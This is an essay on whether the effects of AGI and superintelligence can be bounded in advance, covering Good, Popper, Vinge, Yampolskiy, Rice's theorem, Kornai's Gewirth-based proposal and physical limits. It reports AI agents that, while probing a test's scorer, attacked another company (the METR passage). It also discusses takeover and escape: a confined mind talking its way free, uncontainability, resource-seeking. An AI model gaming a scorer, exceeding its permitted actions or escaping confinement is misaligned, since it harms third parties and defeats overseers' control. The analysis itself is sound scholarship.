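# Bounding the outcomes of advanced artificial general intelligence before it exists

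## What it means to bound an outcome in advance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the cognitive work a capable human can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of them, at almost all cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether anyone can say, before such systems exist, how large, how fast, and how good or bad their effects could be. Some think the attempt is hopeless, while others derive limits from physics or from the pace at which laboratories and factories work. The answer matters to anyone who has to act early. A government that sets aside money for precautions, for example, needs some view of the worst case before it arises.

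### Bounds, forecasts and scenarios

A bound is a claim that an outcome cannot be above, or cannot be below, a stated level. A forecast gives a probability for a defined future event, or a range with a probability for a defined future quantity. A scenario describes a possible course of events in detail and need not include a probability.

An engineer can put a bound on the top speed of a new aluminium airliner before anyone has drawn the wing. Air that comes to rest against the nose of an aircraft heats up to a temperature that depends on the aircraft's speed: T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²), where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound (the Mach number). At cruising height, T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula gives about 117 °C at Mach 2 and about 334 °C at Mach 3, which is well past the point where ordinary aluminium alloys keep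 their strength, so the airliner will not cruise at Mach 3. A bound is only as reliable as its premises, and this one assumes an aluminium airframe. The same formula applied to Lockheed's SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, but the SR-71 was built mostly from titanium and flew above Mach 3 in the 1960s.

The design team for the same airliner might use wind-tunnel data and the record of earlier models to forecast a 90% chance that its top speed will be between Mach 0.86 and Mach 0.90. An airport planner might write a scenario in which a Mach 2 airliner is in service by 2040 and business travellers cross the Atlantic and return the same day. The planner could then work out the effects on hotels and runways without claiming that the scenario will happen.

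These claims differ in how easily they can be refuted. A single flight above the limit refutes a bound. Judging the probabilities in 90% forecasts takes a long record, because even a good forecaster misses one time in ten, so one miss is not a refutation. A scenario is hard to refute without proving that it is impossible.

Readers can easily mistake a forecast for a bound, as a case from November 2026 shows. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked it out with Claude, the company's AI model. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof within a day, and Inc. Russia reported that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had successfully completed a series of technical checks. The Clay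 Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had until recently expected the problem to stand until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested a month earlier that humans and AI together might solve it by 2050. If the proof holds, it came nine years earlier than those forecasters expected, though it is consistent with Tao's suggestion, since "by 2050" includes 2026. Neither date was a bound, because expecting a proof to take years does not show that it could not come sooner.

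Researchers use both methods for advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes between an approach from below, which extrapolates from present systems, and one from above, which starts from the theoretical limit of what any learning agent could achieve. It acknowledges that the first is weak because superintelligence may be very unlike the extrapolation, and the second because a significant gap remains between the theory of ideal agents and anything engineers now build.

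### Capability, speed and value

There are three separate quantities to bound: what the systems can do, how fast the world changes, and how good or bad the result is. A limit on what AI can do does not necessarily limit what can happen, though writers often confuse these quantities and assume it does.

Genewein and colleagues work out what would follow from cheaper computing alone if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods of running a fixed model cut its cost by about a further factor of 3. Together these make running the model about 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they round down to 4. A task that costs a billion dollars in computing today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years, $15,000 in eight, and a little under $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest laboratories can now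 afford would become an ordinary purchase, and they expect large effects on jobs, education and politics from that alone. The calculation assumes that a recent trend continues for a decade. They note that costs might fall more slowly, because the most useful models may need far more computation than today's and companies may spend the new capacity on their own research. Even if the trend lasted only five years, the billion-dollar task would cost about a million dollars.

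Conversely, a system might reason far better than any scientist and still leave much of the world unchanged for a long time, because some processes, such as the growth of a cell culture, do not speed up with greater intelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that even an AI far beyond human level might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

Limits on an AI's abilities also don't rule out the worst outcomes. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith points out that humans took over the planet from other animals despite having worse short-term memory than chimpanzees and worse hearing than rabbits. He guesses, without offering a model, that present AI could take control of the Earth if it had lasting autonomy and memory, capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. His comparison with animals is sounder than this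 guess because it doesn't depend on a particular date or system. Only some abilities decide a contest for control, and humans may stay ahead at a long list of tasks without being ahead in any of those abilities.

A cap on the speed of change also does not limit how good or bad the result can be, since a society can lose control of its affairs slowly. The cap may still improve the odds of a good result, because a change that takes sixty years gives people more chances to notice a mistake than one that takes six.

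### How the definition changes the question

The term AGI is newer than the goal it describes. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed it around 2001 as part of a book title, when "artificial intelligence" covered everything from chess programs to spam filters. Legg and his colleagues later learned that a physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of automated weapons.

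*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg also co-wrote, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. Even with only ten thousand experts, that comes to 100,000 expert-years of work in one year. This definition therefore sets a lower bound on how much thinking a superintelligence could contribute to science. The definition of AGI sets no such bound for the world as a whole, because one copy matches one ordinary person and the total effect depends on how many copies people can afford to run.

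Other definitions change the question further. Huxiu contrasts four of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by economic value, the researcher François Chollet by efficiency in learning new skills, Google DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. The claim that AGI will hardly affect the economy is close to a contradiction if AGI is defined by economic value, but under Chollet's definition it is an open factual claim that could well be true. For the same reason, the arrival dates that experts give in surveys change with the wording.

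"Superintelligence" now has a sense that doesn't imply any level of ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order applies the new name to the same technologies that the law already classed as AI. It also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

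### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The problem of bounding these outcomes goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

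Good's condition already separates capability from value. However capable the machine is, it is the last necessary invention only if it is docile.

Good's argument contains no numbers, and its conclusion is weaker than the word "explosion" suggests. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 10 points. If every later redesign adds 90% as much as the one before, the gains sum to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and no machine in the series ever passes 200. Ability grows without limit if every redesign adds at least as much as the one before. Good's premises allow both outcomes. They also compare the machine with "any man", but large teams build computers, so a machine that outdoes each engineer might still fall short of the whole team. A defender can fairly answer that someone could run many copies of the machine, but the argument then depends on the supply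 of computers.

Genewein and colleagues describe the same issue in terms of growth. Under exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity grows, so the quantity would mathematically reach infinity in a finite time. No physical quantity does this, because frictions in finite systems slow the growth long before then and the curve bends into an S. They write that nobody knows where these frictions begin for AI that automates AI research.

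Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The website Boys Who Cried AI rightly counts this forecast as a failure, but his conditional argument does not depend on the date. He declined to forecast what would follow the first machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The mathematician and novelist Vinge later quoted Good's argument in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* to support his own idea of a "singularity", a point beyond which human foresight fails.

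### Whether AGI already exists

Trying to bound the effects of AGI in advance makes sense only if AGI does not yet exist, and in the autumn of 2026 several prominent people said it already did. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, according to Huxiu, that the term no longer affected the company's contract with Microsoft and had become more of a concept of mission and spirit. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

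The best evidence for their view is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, warned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

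Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a different argument that AGI has already arrived, and he dates it to several years ago. He told the science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he considers them general because people could give them an open-ended range of tasks.

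People who deny that AGI has arrived mean something more demanding by the term. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted it early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than humans do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another early adopter, had used Astra and found that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without exercising judgement and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Huxiu also argues that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, since its real arrival would end the dispute. This argument is poor because people who use a word in four senses can keep disagreeing about it whatever the machines do.

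Two days after the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence in the post. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds pick up in about 20 hours of practice. Musk was judging AI by its strongest abilities, while LeCun was looking at its weakest. Smith also claims that superintelligence is already here, but his claim is more careful than Musk's. He means that AI now combines roughly human skill in language and concepts with the speed and memory computers always had, and he grants that humans remain better at some things.

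If AGI means AI that can do about all the cognitive work a capable human can, it did not yet exist at the end of November 2026, though it may have been close. According to Inc. Russia, Legg had just raised his probability that AGI will arrive by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so he presumably thought it had not arrived yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* on 19 November that AI capable of all remote work might or might not come within a year.

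### Four positions

Some writers think no bound is possible, because people cannot predict what a system more capable than themselves will do. Others hold that physics and the theory of computation set limits that no intelligence can exceed. More optimistic writers expect AI to deliver about a hundred years of scientific progress in about ten. Their critics reply that bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up, will limit the overall pace.

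A person can hold more than one of these views at once. Someone might accept every physical limit, expect a century of science in a decade, and still doubt that anyone can say whether the result will be good. The optimists and their critics disagree about narrower questions, such as how far additional thinking can replace slow experiments and whether AI that helps build its successors yields gains that grow or shrink with each generation. Those who calculate limits and those who think no bound is possible disagree about whether the physical limits are close enough to present life to exclude anything people care about. All of them have to decide how much to trust forecasts about systems unlike any on which forecasters have a record.

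## The case that the effects of a smarter system cannot be bounded

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The oldest argument against bounding the future comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who directed it at Marxists and others who claimed to have found laws that fix the course of history. He called their doctrine historicism, and in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he claimed to have refuted it on purely logical grounds. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that no theory of history can make predictions as theoretical physics does.

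The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Popper defended by arguing that anyone who predicts a discovery in full has already made it. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this reasoning is not a logical proof, but he said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. He published that proof in 1982.

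Popper's argument becomes stronger if machines take over research. It applies to historical events only to the extent that new knowledge influences them. A forecaster in a medieval village could ignore new knowledge for most purposes, because so little of it arrived in a lifetime. If AI systems make discoveries much faster than people do now, more of what happens in any decade will depend on things nobody yet knows.

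McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses Thomas Malthus to illustrate the problem. Malthus compared the growth of population with a finite supply of resources and concluded that mass starvation would soon be inevitable. He had in effect put an upper bound on the number of people the land could feed, but he could not have known what people would later learn about food production, land management and birth control. McDonough also points out that making a prediction can stop it from coming true, as when Marx published his account of the weaknesses of capitalism and so showed capitalists what they had to fix.

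Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't show that there will be any or that it will matter. The objection is correct, but the article also grants that unforeseen knowledge will probably keep shaping history, as it has in the past. Popper's argument is therefore still good, though it rests on experience instead of logic.

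A more serious difficulty is that people can know something about the future without knowing all of it. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He also held that a scientific law can rule out some events even though it cannot narrow the possibilities to one, and a bound is a claim that rules out events. His argument therefore counts against bounds like Malthus's, whose premises describe what people currently know how to do, but not against a bound that follows from a law of nature.

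### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gives a reason to expect a worse problem than the one Popper described. He calls the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Any model of an economy or a war includes assumptions about what the people in it can think of. Those assumptions have worked fairly well because the modeller and the people in the model have had similar minds. Vinge argues that they stop working once something smarter is responsible for most progress.

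Vinge compared the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to the rise of humans. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that did the same at much higher speed would leave people roughly where animals are now. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but now they saw "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present. He said he would be surprised if the change came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast was still open at the end of 2026.

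In Vinge's account, the quality of a mind is a greater difficulty than its speed. He distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality, and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. A superintelligence imagined as a very large and fast research department is only the weak kind. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a historical version of the same worry from Arbital, a website on AI alignment. The argument is that people of the tenth century could not have foreseen what people of the twentieth could do, although both had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe.

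Vinge still thought some things about the future could be predicted. He predicted that the change would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and that attempts to confine such a mind would fail. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge based these predictions about minds much smarter than his own on general considerations about speed and incentives. His claim that the future is unpredictable is therefore much more plausible for detailed models than for every statement about the future.

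Yampolskiy reproduces two early replies that develop this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought the world would settle into whatever state best served the values of the superintelligence's builders. The second prediction depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend, and much of the current disagreement is about whether they can. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested, more modestly, that people could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. His suggestion is the better answer to Vinge because it doesn't require guessing what a superintelligence would want.

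### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to replace Vinge's analogy with a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if its final goals are known.

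Yampolskiy's proof infers that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system, but this inference is open to objection. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program and a faster computer to run it on can learn each of its decisions in advance without being smart. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and that this method is useless for a system that hasn't been built and reckless if the system is too dangerous to run. Because the proof is about predicting decisions "consistently", it rules out only predicting every decision. A complete beginner, for example, can predict a chess program's move when only one is legal.

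Even if the proof is sound, its conclusion is only about actions. Yampolskiy acknowledges this. He writes that his result still allows statistical prediction that does better than chance, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" without being able to predict the steps. He proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after an event. The usual formula is S = Σ p′ log₂(p′/p), where p is the probability the observer gave each possibility before the event, p′ is the probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all possibilities.

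Suppose a beginner watches a strong chess program that has 30 legal moves. The beginner thinks each move is equally likely and gives the program a 99% chance of winning. Whichever move the program makes, the beginner's surprise about the move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. If the beginner still gives the program a 99% chance of winning after the move, the surprise about the winner is zero. Someone who wants to bound a system's effects cares mostly about the result.

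### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as the state of mind in which people considering a sufficiently intelligent program become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers gave up any ability to foresee its moves when they made it play better than they could, but they still knew that it would try to win.

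*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that someone who cannot predict a chess player's moves can still know something about the player. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player who tries to guess the next move can only choose the best one he can find, so in a given position he would make the same guess for either player. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and his belief in Kasparov's skill consists of that expectation.

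*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses chess as an example. The result of a game follows strictly from the moves, and the rules determine which positions lead to a win, but no human can work through all the consequences. A stronger player knows more of them, so when that player makes a strange move, the sensible conclusion is that the move is better than it looks.

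A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's post, objected that this is nothing special, since nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin but anyone can predict that a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads. The commenter is right that unpredictable steps can add up to a predictable total without any intelligence, but the coin tosses and the chess game are predictable for different reasons. Coin tosses are independent and nothing steers them, so their irregularities tend to average out. In chess, the stronger player adjusts each move to what the opponent has done, and so reaches the same result by a different route. Predicting that result depends on knowing what the player is trying to achieve.

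The reply therefore depends on conditions that chess meets unusually well. The program's goal is known, the rules define winning exactly, and nothing outside the board can affect the result. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may know the goal only in vague terms, such as "make the world better". Even if a machine pursued that goal with great skill, an observer would not know what world to expect.

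Even a well-defined goal does not bound a system's side effects. Yampolskiy observes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. A chess program's moves affect only the game, but a system that acts in the world can cause damage while pursuing its goal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on about 700 OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, an AI software platform, during a test of their hacking skills in July. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Someone who knew that the agents were aiming for a good score might have predicted that they would investigate the scorer, but would have had more trouble predicting that they would attack another company.

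Some prediction is possible even if a system's goal is unknown. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. They could infer that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. This illustrates instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as energy. Instrumental convergence is an exception to the claim that nothing can be predicted, but it is not very comforting, because we could predict that a system will gather resources without knowing how many it will take or what it will do with them.

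### What computability theory rules out

Some writers hope to turn claims like Yampolskiy's into a theorem of computer science. The best-known result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any such property, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

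The theorem rests on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936. If a tester could always determine whether a program eventually stops, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and tests whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if the result is "stops" and stopping if the result is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, the tester's result about D is wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

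The same limit applies to other kinds of behaviour. Suppose we take any program P, switch off its output, and add an instruction at the end to print the number 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if P stops. A method that could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints 7 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies this to AI by replacing "print 7" with "harm humans". A program that first runs P and then does something harmful will cause harm if and only if P stops. So no method can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. The paper concludes that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence that could run any program. Two of the co-authors, Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, had earlier made the point informally, in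 a passage Yampolskiy quotes, saying that there are basic limits to what anyone can verify about code without running it.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to methods that must work for every program. We can still prove what some programs will do. For example, reading a program that adds two numbers and stops is enough to prove that it will never print a third. Engineers can also write programs in a form that makes proof easier and refuse to run any that come without a proof. This rule would reject some harmless programs, but it would not let a harmful one through if the proofs covered the right property.

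The argument is also not specific to intelligence. Rice's theorem applied to word processors in 1990, but people could still say a great deal about what a word processor would not do. The harder obstacles for AI are practical. Nobody has a formal definition of harm, a system's effects depend on the world it acts in, and the behaviour of present models comes from billions of numbers set during training. These obstacles may be very hard to overcome, but no theorem shows that they are permanent.

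The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram makes the related claim that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy cites this in support of unpredictability, but he also cites a result by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that weakens the argument. They studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that some irreducible systems become predictable, and even reducible, when described on a larger scale without the small details. As in chess, it can be possible to predict the broad outcome without predicting each step.

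### Kornai's attempt to bound the harm

In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the mathematical linguist András Kornai gives the most ambitious reply to these arguments. He accepts that people can know very little in advance about superintelligent machines and that no physical lock will hold them, but he proposes to use logic to bound what they do.

He begins with what he calls the method of bounds, which gives up precision to gain reliability. Suppose someone has a thousand books and wants to keep the best five hundred by comparing every possible selection. The number of selections is the largest of 1,001 numbers that add up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so it must be greater than their average, 2¹⁰⁰⁰/1001, or about 10²⁹⁸. Even without the exact number, we know that a computer checking a billion selections a second would need more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds, far longer than the universe will last.

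The same method can bound an AI whose inner workings are unknown. An AI might have the goal of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. For a circle of radius 1, the side of the square would have to be √π. Ruler and compass can produce only lengths that can be reached from 1 by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and all of these are solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not a solution of any such equation, so √π isn't either. Kornai observes that the AI will fail whatever its utility function (its numerical scale of preferences) or algorithm, even if it rewrites its own code or runs on a quantum computer.

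This refutes the claim that nothing at all can be known about what a superintelligence will do. But it is a less useful bound than it looks, because it rules out only the exact construction. A geometer can use 355/113 in place of π to construct a square with almost the same area as the circle. For a circle with a radius of one kilometre, the side would be wrong by less than a tenth of a millimetre. So even when a theorem proves an act impossible, an AI may still be able to achieve everything anyone would have wanted from it.

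Kornai wants a guarantee of this strength because he sets a very strict standard of safety. He takes the natural rate of mass extinction, about one in 10⁸ years, as the background risk people already live with. He then assumes that a processor could perform at most 10⁵⁶ operations a year, and concludes that an AGI able to cause an extinction must fail no more than once in 10⁶⁴ operations. His figure for the processor seems too high. One operation per Planck time, the limit he says he is using, gives about 6 × 10⁵⁰ a year and a standard nearer to one failure in 10⁵⁹. The correction makes no difference to his argument. The best measurements in physics are good to about 12 digits, and no physical device comes close to either standard, so he turns to mathematics for the guarantee.

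### Gewirth's argument

The theorem that Kornai hopes for would come from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that any rational agent must accept a moral principle or contradict itself. Gewirth starts from an agent that acts for purposes and can reason about what it does, and he doesn't assume that it cares about anyone else. In Kornai's summary, which follows the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, the agent has to accept these steps:

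1. I do something voluntarily for some purpose.
2. That purpose is good, by my own idea of good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, whether or not anyone else does.
6. Other agents who act for purposes have the same right to theirs.
7. So every such agent has this right.

Gewirth concluded that an agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, and called this the principle of generic consistency. Kornai describes it as a variant of the Golden Rule. The principle would apply to an AGI simply because the AGI acts for purposes and reasons about them.

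Critics have attacked both Gewirth's conclusion and his argument for it. Kornai quotes E. J. Bond's complaint that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence", and replies that he hopes to show exactly this, because more competent AGIs would then restrain less competent ones. Kai Nielsen was sure that the argument had to be wrong somewhere and that the task was to find where.

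One objection concerns the move from step 4 to step 5. A chess player needs her queen to win, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. An agent might likewise value its freedom above everything and defend it by force, yet never claim it as a right. If the agent claims no right for itself, consistency gives it no reason to grant one to others. Gewirth answers this objection and many more at length, and his defenders think he succeeds.

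Kornai plans to settle such disputes by turning the argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. The argument takes up 380 pages in full and 60 in Beyleveld's outline, and a formal version needs a logic that can handle intentions, including ones that fail or change over time. In 2018 David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded a version of it in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs, and confirmed that the conclusion follows from the premises as they had formulated them. This is progress on Kornai's plan, but checking a proof does not show whether its premises are true. A critic who rejects the step from needing freedom to having a right to it can still reject whichever premise supports that step in the formal version.

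### Kornai's conditions

If everything worked, the result would be a one-sided bound that excludes some of the worst outcomes and leaves open how good the others might be. Kornai asks for much less than a full system of ethics, and he doesn't require AGIs to serve people or preserve human values. He also admits that the bound could not be tighter than the one that applies to people, since the next human to be born might become a dictator. This comparison understates the risk from AI, because an AGI, unlike a dictator, could make a million copies of itself.

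Kornai acknowledges that even a flawless proof would not protect humans unless the machines recognised them as agents of the kind the principle covers. People readily poison termites, and they have often denied rights to their enemies by calling them subhuman, so an AGI might likewise decide that humans don't qualify. He suggests building the ability to recognise agents deep into the machines, or proving that any rational agent would give itself that ability, but he has no such proof. He also suggests that humanity could treat its own members better, since it is unclear why a higher intelligence should look kindly on a species that allows man-made famines.

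The machines would also have to act on what they had proved. People often hold contradictory beliefs without much discomfort, and Kornai sees self-deception as a serious danger for AGIs too. The principle also applies only to agents. In Kornai's terms, a system that pursues goals it did not choose is an instrument, and its maker is responsible for it. He thinks such semi-autonomous systems are the main threat, but his bound doesn't directly cover them.

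Kornai proposes a further theorem to deal with agents who refuse to be rational. It would show that no system of logic can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Kornai reasons that AGIs with better logic would then have an evolutionary advantage, would accept the principle, and would restrain the others. He calls these remarks speculative. A system that can prove more theorems isn't necessarily better at surviving, and one that can prove the principle may still not follow it.

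This last gap is the main weakness of the proposal. Kornai wants ethical principles to bind AGIs as theorems about circles do. Lindemann's theorem means that nobody can square the circle, whether or not they accept the proof. Gewirth's result, if it is a theorem, means only that an agent contradicts itself when it violates someone's rights, but the agent can still violate them.

### Whether intelligence restricts goals

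Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is directly opposed to Kornai's hope. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at predicting, planning and inventing, and use those abilities to make as many paper clips as possible.

Kornai grants that humans largely fit the orthogonality thesis, since they are free to choose their final goals, but he adds that intelligence and goals are correlated in practice. He cites people's career choices and a negative correlation between IQ and crime. This is poor evidence about machines, because humans share a biology and an upbringing among other humans that an AI would not have. His better argument is that a valid proof of Gewirth's principle would override the thesis for any AGI able to understand the proof.

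Whether a machine would act on Gewirth's argument depends on what "intelligence" includes. If it means skill at finding means to an end, a machine could accept the argument and keep making paper clips, just as a person can accept the case for vegetarianism and still eat meat. If intelligence also requires acting on every conclusion one accepts, a fully intelligent machine would have to change its behaviour. A paper-clip maker that ignored the conclusion would then not count as fully intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. Bostrom needs only the narrower sense, which is also the one that matters for bounding harm.

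The orthogonality thesis implies that tests of a system's capability will not reveal its goals. Predicting the outcome the way one predicts the winner of a chess game therefore requires separate evidence about the system's goal, from how people built it or how it has behaved. The thesis does not show that a superintelligence would have bad goals, or even that bad goals are likely.

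## The case that physics and computation set outer limits

Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities, which leads to limits that anyone can calculate. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even a superintelligence would need an energy source, such as the Sun or nuclear fuel, and equipment to collect and move the energy. Many physical limits are so far beyond anything engineers now build that they exclude very little.

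### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Lloyd (2000) explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that erasing a bit cannot destroy the information in it, because the laws of motion never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. The information moves either to another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

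A large data centre shows how loose this limit is. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the power of the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts. At Landauer's limit, that much power could erase about 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Suppose the centre performs 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, including the energy for cooling, which is roughly right for recent AI chips at full speed. That gives about 9.5 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If each operation erases about 1,000 bits in the chip's logic gates, the centre erases about 10²⁴ bits a second, or about 1/350,000 of the limit. If we count only the 16 bits that disappear when two 16-bit numbers become one, the centre erases about 1/22,000,000 of the limit.

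A data centre operating at the limit could therefore do all its present work on between 43 watts and 2.7 kilowatts, the power of a light bulb or a kettle. If energy efficiency improved by 50% a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for computation per dollar, chips would still take more than 30 years to reach the limit.

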